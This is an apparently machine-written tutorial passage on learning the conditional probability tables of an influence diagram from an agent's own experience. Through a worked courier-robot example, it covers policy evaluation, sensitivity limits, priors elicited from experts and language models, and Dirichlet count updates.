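# Learning the probability tables of an influence diagram from an agent's own experience

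## Influence diagrams and agents that decide with them

An influence diagram, which artificial intelligence textbooks often call a decision network, is a directed graph that represents a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the agent's choices, the uncertain events that matter to those choices, and the value of the results. Its arcs show which nodes bear on which others. The diagram also includes the probabilities of the events and the utilities of the results. A program can use the graph and these numbers to compute the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Standard examples include a patient deciding whether to have a brain biopsy before treatment, an oil prospector who can pay for a seismic test before drilling, and a robot choosing a route through a building.

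The utilities usually come from whoever the agent works for. The probabilities are harder to get right, and an agent with wrong probabilities will choose badly however well it computes. An agent that faces the same kind of decision many times can correct its probabilities using the outcomes of its actions. Learning from this experience is difficult because the agent's choices determine which events it sees, some results never enter its records, and it must keep deciding with the probabilities while it is still correcting them.

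Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date their invention of the diagrams to the mid-1970s, when a single compact picture replaced decision trees, which need a separate branch for every sequence of choices and events. According to Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor…*, their founding paper circulated as a technical report from 1981 but reached a journal only in 2005. For years, experts supplied the probabilities. In *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (1989), Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull had three paediatric cardiologists estimate nearly 1,000 of them for a Bayesian network on congenital heart disease. A Bayesian network is in effect an influence diagram without choices or utilities. Judea Pearl's *Influence Diagrams* (2005) argues that Bayesian networks became the focus of research because the original diagrams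 lacked a formal basis for reading off independencies and computing efficiently. Methods for learning the probabilities therefore developed around Bayesian networks. Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen's *Sequential updating of conditional probabilities on directed graphical structures* (1990) showed how to revise them locally as cases accumulate, and *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (1993), by Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, applied the approach to a medical example. David Heckerman's *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (1995) extended it to influence diagrams, reasoning that a decision maker already knows its own decisions and utilities and needs to learn only the chance part.

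### Nodes, arcs and tables

A chance node represents an uncertain event and has a fixed set of possible states, such as "rain" and "no rain". A decision node represents a choice, and its states are the available actions. A utility node assigns a number to each combination of the things the agent cares about. Most drawings use ovals for chance nodes, rectangles for decisions and a diamond for utility.

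If an arc runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second. An arc's meaning depends on the kind of node it points to, as Poole and Mackworth explain in *Sequential Decisions*, a section of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An arc into a chance node means that the event's probabilities depend on the parent, and an arc into the utility node means that the utility depends on the parent. An arc into a decision node is an information arc, which means that the agent will have observed the parent's state by the time it chooses.

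The information arcs into a decision record only what the agent will have seen when it decides. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter warns against people's habit of reading these arcs as showing what the decision "depends upon", because every part of the diagram contributes to a good decision. In his example, a traveller books a holiday activity after hearing a long-range weather forecast. Arcs run from the weather to the forecast and from the forecast to the booking, so the weather is upstream of the decision, but the traveller books without knowing what the weather will be.

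The graph must have no directed cycles. If it has several decisions, they must be ordered in time, and the usual methods also assume that at each decision the agent remembers everything it knew and did at earlier ones.

Each chance node has a conditional probability table, which holds the probabilities of the node's states for each combination of its parents' states. Each column of the table covers one combination, and its numbers sum to one. If a node has no parents, its table has a single column. In *Belief Networks*, from the same textbook, a fire alarm has two parents, a fire and someone tampering with the equipment, so its table has four columns. The alarm sounds with probability 0.99 if there is a fire and no tampering, 0.5 if there are both, 0.85 if there is only tampering and 0.0001 if there is neither.

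A probability table has one column for each combination of the parents' states, so it grows quickly as parents are added. Ten parents with two states each require 1,024 columns. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites this growth, and the fact that tables are undefined for parents with continuous values, as reasons to replace tables with small neural networks. Large tables are also harder for an agent to learn from experience, because a column gains direct evidence only when its combination of parents' states comes up.

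Decision nodes have no probability table. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) formally defines influence diagrams whose arcs all represent causes. In that definition, the model specifies probabilities for every node except the decisions, and the agent supplies the probabilities for those.

### Policies and how to solve a diagram

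A policy, a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent may have observed, fills the gap. Someone who hears one of three forecasts and then takes or leaves an umbrella has two options for each forecast, which makes eight policies. *Sequential Decisions* also has an example with two linked decisions, whether to check for smoke and whether to call the fire department, which allows 1,024 policies even though every variable is yes-or-no.

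To compare policies, consider every possible world, meaning every way of assigning a state to each chance and decision node. A world ω fits a policy π if each decision in ω is the one that π prescribes. The expected utility of the policy is then

$$E[u \mid \pi] \;=\; \sum_{\omega \text{ fits } \pi} u(\omega)\, \prod_{X} P\big(X = x_\omega \mid \text{parents of } X \text{ as in } \omega\big)$$

where u(ω) is the utility of the world and the product runs over the chance nodes, taking one number from each table. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds a point that matters for learning: the probabilities of a node that does not descend from any decision are the same under every policy. An agent's choices can change what it sees of such a node, but they cannot change how the node behaves.

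For a small diagram, a program can apply the formula to each policy and keep the best. This soon becomes impractical as diagrams grow, since a decision with five two-state parents has 32 possible observations and more than four billion possible rules. Variable elimination, the method in *Sequential Decisions*, avoids listing every policy by working backwards. It first averages over the chance nodes that the agent will not have observed. It then takes the last decision, finds the best action for each state of that decision's parents, and stores the value of that action in place of the decision. This leaves one fewer decision, and the procedure repeats until none remain.

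Shachter's equivalent procedure, published in 1986, works on the graph itself. It removes a chance node by taking an expectation and a decision node by maximising, and it uses Bayes' theorem to reverse any arc that prevents a removal. A chance or decision node with no children, which he calls barren, has no effect on utility, so the procedure can remove it at once unless the agent has already observed it. Commercial programs use different methods by default. According to *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026), GeNIe computes the expected utility of every feasible policy, while Hugin starts from one policy and improves it until no change to a single decision rule increases expected utility.

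### A courier robot with two routes

A courier robot has to deliver a parcel and can take a short route or a long one. The short route runs through a corridor that is crowded with probability 0.4 and clear with probability 0.6. Before it chooses, the robot gets a reading from a sensor near the corridor. The sensor reads "busy" with probability 0.8 if the corridor is crowded and 0.2 if it is clear; otherwise it reads "quiet". Arriving on time is worth 10 and arriving late is worth 0. The chance of being on time depends on the route and, for the short route, on the corridor:

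| Arrival | Short, clear | Short, crowded | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Late | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The diagram has a chance node for the corridor, one for the reading and one for the arrival, a decision node for the route, and a utility node. Arcs run from corridor to reading, from corridor and route to arrival, and from arrival to utility. An information arc runs from reading to route. The long route avoids the corridor, so the arrival table needs only one column for it, whatever the corridor's state. The three probability tables therefore have six columns in all: one for the corridor, two for the reading and three for the arrival.

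The robot sees the corridor's true state only if it takes the short route. Another chance node can represent this, with the states "clear", "crowded" and "unseen" and with the corridor and the route as its parents. *Sequential Decisions* treats smoke in a similar way, with an agent that sees smoke only if there is some and the agent looks. The robot sees the corridor after choosing its route, and what it sees has no effect on utility, so the node is barren and a solver can delete it without changing the answer. For learning, however, it is the most important node in the diagram, because it determines what the robot's records contain.

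Without the sensor, the short route gets the robot there on time with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, so its expected utility is 6.6. The long route has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7.0, so the robot should take it. If p is the probability that the corridor is crowded, the short route's expected utility is 9 − 6p, which exceeds 7.0 only when p is below one third. Here p is 0.4.

With the sensor, the robot can choose a route for each reading. A "busy" reading has probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 and a "quiet" one 0.56. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the corridor is crowded is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.56 ≈ 0.14 after "quiet", which is below one third, and 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73 after "busy", which is above it.

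| Reading | Probability of reading | Probability of crowding | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.56 | 0.14 | 8.14 | 7.0 |
| Busy | 0.44 | 0.73 | 4.64 | 7.0 |

The best policy is to go short after "quiet" and long after "busy", which earns 0.56 × 8.14 + 0.44 × 7.0 = 7.64 on average. Of the other three policies, always long earns 7.0, always short 6.6, and the reverse of the best policy 5.96. Variable elimination gives the same answer without dividing by the probability of the reading. It computes 4.56 for short and 3.92 for long after "quiet", and 2.04 for short and 3.08 for long after "busy", then adds the larger value from each pair to get 4.56 + 3.08 = 7.64.

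The sensor is therefore worth 0.64 per trip. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the robot has an observation incentive for the reading, because the best achievable utility is strictly higher with the information arc than without it. Shachter's upper bound on the value of such information is the value of clairvoyance, the gain from seeing the uncertain event itself before choosing. A robot that could see the corridor in advance would take the short route when it was clear and the long one when it was crowded, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2. That is 1.2 more than the 7.0 it can earn without the sensor, so the sensor provides a little over half of the maximum gain.

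*One-Off Decisions*, also from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, works through a similar problem. Their delivery robot can fall down the stairs, with probability 0.2 on the short way and 0.01 on the long way, and it can wear protective pads that slow it down. Taking the short way with pads has the highest expected utility, at 83, compared with 80.6 for the short way without pads and 79.2 for the better of the two long options. The margins are small here too, so a modest error in the accident table would change the best decision.

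### The deliberation loop

The probabilities above are the true ones, and the robot does not know them. Its diagram holds estimates, and it uses them on every trip in a repeating cycle, the deliberation loop:

1. It observes the sensor reading.
2. It computes the expected utility of each route for that reading, using its current tables.
3. It takes the route with the higher expected utility.
4. It records the case: the reading, the route, what it saw of the corridor (if anything) and whether it arrived on time.
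5. It updates its tables from the case and waits for the next parcel.

An agent that only solved its diagram would need only the first three steps. Learning happens in the fifth step, using what the fourth produces, and the revised probabilities are first used in step 2 of the next trip. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull separate using probabilities from revising them at the same point. For the current case, their method uses the mean value of each probability and ignores its uncertainty. The evidence from that case is then added to the counts behind the mean, which revises it for the next case. In *Prototypical Applications*, Poole and Mackworth list the inputs of a delivery robot as prior knowledge, past experience, goals and preferences, and stimuli. In the courier's loop, these supply the first tables, the updates, the utilities and the sensor readings, respectively.

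Other kinds of agent use similar loops. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys agents with separate beliefs, goals and plans. Some hold their beliefs in Bayesian networks and revise them after feedback from the environment. Others keep their beliefs as text and have a large language model revise them. The survey argues that an agent needs to learn while it runs, because feedback on its actions keeps arriving.

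The courier robot's records are complete for some trips and incomplete for others. On one trip, the sensor reads "quiet", and the robot takes the short route, finds the corridor crowded and arrives late. This case is complete, and it adds evidence to the corridor table, the "crowded" column of the reading table and the "short, crowded" column of the arrival table. On another trip, the sensor reads "busy", and the robot takes the long route and arrives on time. This case adds evidence to the "long" column of the arrival table, but the corridor's state is missing, so the robot cannot tell which column of the reading table the "busy" reading belongs in. A robot that follows the best policy records an incomplete case on 44% of its trips.

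A robot with wrong tables may do better or worse than that, depending on which way they are wrong. Suppose only the probability of crowding is wrong, by 0.3. If the robot believes it is 0.1, then even after "busy" it puts the chance of a crowded corridor at only 0.31, just under the threshold. It always goes short and earns 6.6 per trip, 1.04 less than the best policy. But it sees the corridor every time, finds it crowded four times as often as its table predicts, and can soon correct the number. If the robot believes the probability is 0.7 instead, it puts the chance of crowding at 0.37 even after "quiet" and always goes long. The loss is smaller, 0.64 per trip, but the robot never enters the corridor, so it never sees whether the corridor is crowded. Its only evidence of the mistake is indirect, because the sensor reads "quiet" on 56% of trips when the robot's tables predict 38%.

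## Choosing which tables to learn and setting their first values

Heckerman argues that the decision maker needs to learn only the chance nodes' probabilities, and the arcs between chance nodes if those are uncertain, because it already knows the rest of the influence diagram. It specifies the information arcs, the arcs into the utility node, and the utilities. It also knows which action it took in every case, provided it recorded the action.

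The learner can then turn the influence diagram into a Bayesian network by treating each decision as a chance node, and use existing methods for learning Bayesian networks. If this produces a table for a decision, the learner should discard it, because it describes only how the agent used to choose.

Heckerman requires that the agent record every decision and that the information arcs and the utility node's parents be the same in every case. Only information arcs may run into a decision, and adding them must not create a directed cycle. The learning method also requires all the cases to come from one fixed set of probabilities. To update each column separately, the agent must observe every variable in every case, and its uncertainty about one column must be independent of its uncertainty about the others.

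The courier's graph meets the conditions on arcs, but its cases are incomplete whenever the robot takes the long route. Its records of decisions could also be wrong if a locked door sometimes forces the robot onto the long route after it has chosen the short one. If the log shows only the choice, arrivals by the long route are counted in the short route's columns. The diagram then needs another chance node for the route actually travelled, with the chosen route as its parent.

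### Whether to learn the utilities

For an agent's own diagram, the claim about utilities is true almost by definition. The utility table expresses what the agent is supposed to want, so the robot cannot learn from its deliveries that 10 was the wrong value for arriving on time. Apparent counterexamples usually involve a chance event that the diagram leaves out. Suppose the courier's owner pays a fine for some late parcels but not others. The robot does not know what lateness costs, but it can find out by learning the probability of a fine from experience. If the modeller adds a chance node for the fine between the arrival and the utility, that probability goes in an ordinary probability table and the utility of each fine stays fixed.

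The claim fails when the utilities belong to someone else. A program that advises a customer or plays against an opponent has to infer that person's utilities from their choices. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, assumed that the observed agent is rational, so that the action it takes has at least as high an expected utility as any alternative. Each choice gives an inequality that rules out some utility functions. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), their method treats utility as a weighted sum of parts with known weights and unknown values. It uses a Bayesian prior to choose among the functions that satisfy the inequalities. Such a prior can come from data. Chajewska (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, estimates how utilities vary between people from a database of partly elicited utility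 functions.

In the courier example, the inequalities give only a range for an unknown utility. Suppose an observer knows the robot's probability tables and its values for arriving on time and late, but suspects that it also loses some utility d whenever it enters a crowded corridor. After "quiet", the short route is worth 8.14 − 0.14d and the long one 7.0, so if the robot takes the short route, d is at most 8. After "busy", the short route is worth 4.64 − 0.73d, so if the robot takes the long route, d is at least −3.25. Every value between those limits is consistent with both choices. Watching more trips does not narrow the range, because the robot only repeats the same two choices, so only the prior can make some values in the range more probable than others.

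Suppose the robot goes long after "quiet". An observer who trusts the robot's probabilities will conclude that d is at least 8, while one who is sure that d is zero will conclude that the robot underestimates the short route. The choice alone cannot show which observer is right, because it depends on both beliefs and utilities, so methods have to fix one to infer the other. Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005), in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, assume that the observer knows the agent's probabilities. They also assume that the agent is not running a similar algorithm on the observer, since the two could then keep predicting each other's predictions for ever. Milch and Koller (2013), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, mainly reason in the opposite direction, from known preferences to what the agent has observed. In their example, Iraq may have tested an anthrax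 vaccine, so its purchase of anthrax is evidence about whether the vaccine works. Their method requires the agents to share a prior and differ only in their observations.

An observer can also keep several candidate diagrams of the other agent and give each a probability. If none predicts the agent's behaviour well, the observer can alter the abilities, beliefs or preferences in one of them. This has the same difficulty, because changing either the beliefs or the preferences may correct the same bad prediction.

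Real decision makers are also inconsistent. In *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, Nielsen and Jensen (2004) point out that a single utility function can rarely explain everything a person does, and that standard methods may then find only a trivial one. They treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. In their experiments, the estimates converged toward that function even with very few observations.

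The courier needs none of this, because its owner has specified the utilities. Any two numbers would lead to the same choices as 10 and 0, as long as the higher one is for arriving on time, because the best route would still be the one more likely to get the parcel there on time.

### Finding the tables that matter

The agent doesn't need to learn tables for barren nodes, or for nodes that become barren once those are removed. For instance, whether the recipient thanks the robot depends on the arrival, but if the thanks affect nothing the owner values, the numbers in that node's table don't matter. Hansen and colleagues describe a similar test for observations. An observation belongs to a decision's "relevant past" only if, in some situation, changing it would change the best action. The time of day is not part of the relevant past if the corridor is equally busy at all hours.

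The robot should still keep the node that records what it sees in the corridor, although that node is barren too. The node adds no probabilities to learn, because the corridor and the route together determine its state.

The remaining tables do not all need the same precision. In *Heckerthoughts*, Heckerman (2023) observes that people can rarely claim that their degree of belief is 0.601 rather than 0.599, and that decisions are seldom sensitive to such small differences. Sensitivity analysis identifies the exceptions by varying one number while holding the others fixed, to find the value at which the best action changes.

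Take the chance a of arriving on time through a clear corridor. After "quiet", the corridor is crowded with probability 1/7, and the two routes are equally good when

$$10\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\,a + \tfrac{1}{7}\times 0.3\right) = 7.0$$

which gives a = 0.767. Below that value the robot should go long even after "quiet". The same calculation for the other columns gives these limits:

| Probability | True value | Best policy stays the same if the value is |
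|---|---|---|
| Corridor is crowded | 0.4 | between 0.111 and 0.667 |
| Sensor reads "busy" if crowded | 0.8 | above 0.4 |
| Sensor reads "busy" if clear | 0.2 | below 0.733 |
| On time by short route, clear | 0.9 | above 0.767 |
| On time by short route, crowded | 0.3 | below 0.625 |
| On time by long route | 0.7 | between 0.464 and 0.814 |

The robot would choose the same routes even if its estimate for either column of the sensor's table were off by almost 0.4. But an overestimate of 0.12 for the long route changes the policy, as does an underestimate of 0.14 for the short route through a clear corridor, so these two columns deserve the most care.

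Each limit holds only while the other columns keep the values used to calculate it. Suppose the robot puts the chance of being on time at 0.82 for the short route through a clear corridor and at 0.76 for the long route. Both numbers are within their limits, but together they make the short route worth 7.46 after "quiet" and the long one 7.6, so the robot takes the long route. The robot has only estimates of the columns' values, so it should repeat the analysis as the estimates change.

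As with the probability of crowding, the direction of an error matters as well as its size. A robot that puts the long route at 0.85, which is too high, will take it on every trip, and each trip gives it evidence of the error. If it instead puts the short route through a clear corridor at 0.7, which is too low, it will also take the long route every time, but those trips give it no evidence about the short route. The first value of this column therefore matters more than its margin suggests.

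### Keeping the tables small

Crowding in the corridor is only one thing that might delay the courier, and each further cause adds a parent to the arrival table. Suppose the modeller adds five more two-state hazards on the short route: a wet floor, a closed fire door, a cleaning cart, a broken light and a stack of pallets. Arrival now has seven parents, including the route, so a full table needs 2⁷ = 128 columns. Each column has one number to learn, because the chance of being late follows from the chance of being on time. If each hazard is present on one trip in ten, independently of the others, then any particular three occur together without the others on fewer than one short trip in a thousand.

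A tree-structured table splits on one parent at a time and stops when the remaining parents make no difference. The courier's arrival table already does this, because it has a single column for the long route. With six hazards, the table needs 65 columns, 64 for the short route and one for the long route. *Exploiting the Rule Structure for Decision Making within the Independent Choice Logic* (2013) applies the same idea to a whole decision problem by writing probabilities and utilities as rules. In one example, the utility depends on a decision with three options, an event with three states and another event with two. A full table would have 18 entries, but eight rules are enough, partly because one option has the same utility whatever happens.

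Intermediate variables remove more columns. If the crowd, the cart and the pallets affect arrival only by obstructing the corridor, and the floor, the door and the light only by slowing the robot down, the diagram can have a node for each of these two effects. Each node has three parents and needs eight columns. Arrival then needs four columns for the short route and one for the long route, which makes 21 in total. It is best to choose intermediate variables that the robot can measure, such as its speed, because otherwise their states will be missing from every case.

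A noisy-OR table needs still fewer numbers. It assumes that each hazard that is present can make the robot late independently of the others. If hazard i does so with probability qᵢ, and something outside the list does so with probability q₀, then

$$P(\text{late}) = 1 - (1-q_0)\prod_{i \text{ present}} (1-q_i)$$

In the courier's table, the chance of being late is 0.1 when the corridor is clear and 0.7 when it is crowded, so q₀ = 0.1 and q = 2/3 for crowding. If a wet floor has q = 0.5, the chance of being late with both hazards is 1 − 0.9 × 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.85, which the robot can estimate before it has met them together. Six hazards need seven numbers, q₀ and one q for each hazard, plus one for the long route.

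| Form of the arrival table | Numbers to learn | Numbers saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 128 | 0 |
| Tree | 65 | 63 |
| Tree with two intermediate variables | 21 | 107 |
| Tree with noisy-OR | 8 | 120 |

The noisy-OR assumption can be wrong. For example, a crowd behind a closed fire door does not delay anyone who has already turned back. Noisy-OR also makes updating harder. If the robot is late on a day with a crowd and a wet floor, it cannot tell which was responsible, so it has to divide the evidence between the two.

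### Where the first values come from

The robot needs numbers in every column before its first trip. Experts can supply them directly, even for combinations that rarely occur. Heckerman describes a way to obtain a probability from someone who finds it hard to name one. The person imagines a wheel of fortune with part of its area shaded, and adjusts that part until the wheel seems as likely to stop there as the event is to happen. The shaded fraction is then their probability. Recent experiences and the wording of the question can still make the answers inaccurate.

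Old records may suit one table and not another. Logs from human couriers in the same building would be a good source for how often the corridor is crowded, but a poor one for arrival times, because people do not move at the robot's speed. A simulator can produce as many cases as the modeller wants for any column, including the rare ones, but running 10,000 simulated trips reduces only the random error in the estimates. If the simulated crowds part too easily for the robot, all of those trips will share the same bias.

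Language models are the newest source of first values. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 on 80 published Bayesian networks, giving them the graph and a description of each node and asking for the probabilities. All the non-reasoning models came closer to the published tables than a uniform guess did. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. Asking about each state separately and rescaling the answers to sum to one usually worked better than asking for a whole column at once. Estimates taken from the probabilities that the models assigned to their own output words were worse than random numbers. The published networks may have been in the models' training data, so the results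 could be better than a modeller would get for a new building.

A language model's stated confidence is much less reliable than its estimate. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 population statistics with 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models were more accurate, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. In a small trial, web search made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro less accurate. On questions about American health, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. If a model similarly underestimated the corridor's crowding, the courier could probably correct the error soon, because it would keep entering a corridor it expected to be clear.

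Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. They set aside 30% of the answers and compared them with the true values to see how far the errors exceeded the stated widths. They then widened the remaining intervals to match, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. A modeller can do the same only with similar questions whose answers are known.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had six language models give probability distributions for 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health, and found such estimates about as useful as five real samples. The estimate from o4-mini alone was closer to the truth than five samples were on 37% of the job statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 74% of the health statistics. Combining the estimate with the five samples gave a better result than combining an uninformative prior with them about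 70% of the time in all three areas. *AutoElicit* (2024) also found that priors from language models let predictive models reach better accuracy or lower error with fewer data points. Language models did best on health in *OpenEstimate* but worst on it in the study by Hobor and colleagues, which compared them with a constant guess of 50% instead of with samples. The usefulness of a language model's estimates in one domain is therefore a poor guide to their usefulness in another.

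Language models can also propose the graph itself. Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, had one model suggest causal links in data about sleep and health and another check them. The resulting network had lower entropy than a human-built one, so its predictions were more definite but not necessarily more accurate. The procedure could also introduce dependencies that do not exist.

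Newer models have replaced all those tested in these studies, so the accuracy figures may be out of date. A modeller can run the same tests on a current model before relying on its estimates.

### How much weight the first values get

The prior sample size of a column is the number of cases that its first values are worth. If the first value is q, the prior sample size is n, and the robot then sees N cases of which c arrived on time, its estimate becomes

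$$\frac{nq + c}{n + N}$$

The estimate starts at q and moves toward the observed proportion as N grows relative to n. The next section derives this rule from the Dirichlet distribution.

A stated interval implies a sample size. Suppose a language model estimates the long route's chance of being on time at 0.7, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 0.8, which is roughly the precision of 80 cases. If the interval has to be three times as wide to be accurate, the sample size falls to about 8. The intervals in Hobor and colleagues' study were so narrow that a robot taking such an interval at face value would give the estimate far too much weight.

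Heckerman's method sets the sample sizes for a whole diagram at once. The user supplies a complete network of first values and one number, the equivalent sample size, to express their confidence in all of them. Each column gets a share of that number in proportion to how often its combination of parents' states should occur. With a total of 20 and the courier's true probabilities, the corridor's column gets all 20, of which 8 are "crowded". In the sensor's table, the column for a crowded corridor therefore gets 8 and the one for a clear corridor 12. If the user assumes that the robot takes each route half the time, the arrival table's columns get 10 for long, 6 for short and clear, and 4 for short and crowded. Columns for rare combinations start with small sample sizes, so they change quickly once cases arrive. The user can instead set each column's size separately, which makes sense if the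 first values come from different sources. For example, a caretaker might know a lot about the corridor but nothing about robots.

If the prior sample size is too large, the robot is slow to abandon a mistake. Suppose its first value for the long route is 0.85, when the true value is 0.7. It then always takes the long route, losing 0.64 units of utility per trip on average, until its estimate falls below 0.814 and the policy becomes correct. If late arrivals occur at their average rate, this takes about 2 trips with a prior sample size of 5, about 7 with 20, and about 32 with 100. With 100, the robot loses around 20 units of utility in total.

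If the prior sample size is too small, the robot abandons a correct value too easily. Suppose the first value for the short route through a clear corridor is 0.9, which is right, with a prior sample size of 5. One late arrival lowers the estimate to 4.5/6 = 0.75, below the threshold of 0.767. If the other tables have not changed, the robot then stops using the short route, even though one clear trip in ten is expected to be late. It will not try the corridor again until late arrivals on the long route make that route look worse. With a prior sample size of 20, it would take four late arrivals in a row to have this effect. Renda and colleagues' language models were worth five cases, so with a prior of that size a single late parcel could make the robot abandon the short route.

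Nafar and colleagues found the same trade-off across many networks when they turned GPT-4o's estimates into prior counts and added simulated data. The gain over a uniform prior was largest with 3 to 30 samples, and the estimates combined with only 3 samples did better than 30 samples alone. With 10,000 samples, the data alone did best. The prior sample size in this experiment was only one divided by the number of samples, so a column with even one case relied mostly on the data, and much of the benefit must have come from columns with no cases. A prior sample size five times larger gave worse results.

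When they used the networks to classify real cases, they chose much larger sizes, at least half the number of training examples. With 10 examples and graphs learned from the data, the average score rose from 0.63 to 0.70. With the full training data, it rose only from 0.71 to 0.72. On one dataset where the data alone gave a perfect score, the prior lowered it to 0.93. They could choose the size by testing several values on spare data, but the courier has no such data before its first trip, so it has to choose a size in advance. The sensitivity limits show which columns a bad choice would harm most.

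## Updating a table by counting, in a stable and in a changing world

On a trip where the robot sees every variable, it adds one to a count in each table, in the column that the case belongs to. The new proportions in those columns become the new probabilities. The Dirichlet distribution justifies this rule and shows how much uncertainty remains after any number of cases.

### The Dirichlet update

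Consider one column with several states, whose true probabilities θ₁, θ₂ and so on the agent does not know. A Dirichlet distribution describes the agent's uncertainty about them with one positive number αₖ for each state:

$$p(\theta) \;\propto\; \prod_k \theta_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

Suppose the agent then sees state k in Nₖ cases. If the true probabilities are θ, those cases have probability ∏ θₖ^Nₖ. Bayes' theorem multiplies this by the prior. Both are products of powers of the same θₖ, so the exponents add:

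$$p(\theta \mid \text{cases}) \;\propto\; \prod_k \theta_k^{\alpha_k + N_k - 1}$$

The result is another Dirichlet distribution, with αₖ + Nₖ in place of αₖ, so the agent needs to store only the counts. If s is their sum, the sample size, then the probability that the next case will be in state k is the mean of θₖ, and the variance of θₖ measures how uncertain that mean is:

$$m_k = \frac{\alpha_k + N_k}{s}, \qquad v_k = \frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{s+1}$$

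The mean is the previous section's weighted average of the first value and the observed proportion. The variance formula gives the sample size that a stated interval implies. *aHUGIN* (Olesen, Lauritzen and Jensen, 2013), which describes a program from 1992, uses it to turn an estimate of 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.05 into counts of 31.5 and 58.5.

Every starting count must be above zero. In a medical example from *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an untreated patient can stay in the same condition or move to one of two others, and one observed move changes the counts from (5, 1, 0) to (5, 2, 0). The probability of that move rises from 1/6 to 2/7, but the other move still has probability zero, and if it happened, Bayes' theorem would require dividing by zero. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online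 Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) applies the same update to agents that keep a column for each combination of situation and action. It describes a count of 1 for every state as a common choice when there is no prior knowledge.

Now take the courier's column for the short route through a clear corridor, and suppose the robot knows nothing about it. It starts with one count for "on time" and one for "late", which gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. With that estimate the robot would always go long, so suppose its owner sends it the short way until it has found the corridor clear ten times. It arrives on time on nine of those trips and late on one. The counts are now 10 and 2, the mean is 10/12 = 0.83, and the standard deviation is

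$$\sqrt{\frac{0.833 \times 0.167}{13}} \approx 0.10$$

The two prior counts put the estimate below the observed proportion of 0.9, which is also the true value. The estimate is above 0.767, the limit at which the robot should stop using the short route after "quiet". But the distribution gives a 23% probability that the true value is below the limit, and its 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.98.

The interval narrows slowly as cases accumulate. With a proportion of 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.09 at a sample size of 10, 0.03 at 100 and 0.009 at 1,000, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. The columns also fill at different speeds. A robot that follows the best policy gets a case for the short route through a clear corridor on 48% of its trips, for the long route on 44%, and for the short route through a crowd on only 8%. *Learning Belief Networks*, from an earlier edition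 of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, warns that estimates from columns with very few cases overfit.

To choose a route, the robot needs only the mean of each unknown probability. The expected utility of a route is a sum of products, each containing one number from each table. If the robot's uncertainties about different columns are independent, the mean of each product is the product of the means. Using the means therefore gives the right expected utility for the next trip, however uncertain the robot is about the probabilities.

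### When the columns can learn separately

The same independence allows the robot to update each column alone. Heckerman calls it parameter independence, and Olesen and colleagues divide it into two assumptions. Global independence means that learning about one table reveals nothing about another, and local independence means the same for the columns within a table. The prior for the whole diagram is then a product of Dirichlet distributions, one per column. The probability of a complete case is a product of one number from each table, so the posterior is also a product with one factor per column.

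These assumptions concern the agent's beliefs about the probabilities, and the events themselves can still be related. Crowding makes the courier late, for instance, but the agent can infer little about how fast the robot moves through a crowd from how often the corridor is crowded.

Local independence fails if something outside the diagram affects several columns at once. Suppose the robot's wheels are either sound or worn, with equal probability, and it cannot tell which. With sound wheels, it arrives on time with probability 0.9 by the short route through a clear corridor and 0.7 by the long route. With worn wheels, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Before the first trip, the estimate for the short route is 0.75. The robot then takes the long route four times and is late three times. By Bayes' theorem, the wheels are worn with probability 0.82, so the estimate for the short route should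 fall to 0.65. A robot that updates each column alone would leave it at 0.75, because it has made no trips through the corridor.

Olesen and colleagues' remedy is to add the hidden cause to the graph as an extra parent, which they call a type variable. The agent updates the probabilities of the types after each case and uses them for the next. They cite a model of diabetes that adapts to each patient's metabolism in this way. The extra parent makes the table larger. For example, a node for the wheels would double the courier's arrival table from three columns to six.

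### Fading old counts

The Dirichlet update gives every case the same weight, whenever it happened. In the worked example, the late trip could have come first or last and the counts would still be 10 and 2. Equal weighting is correct if the probabilities never change.

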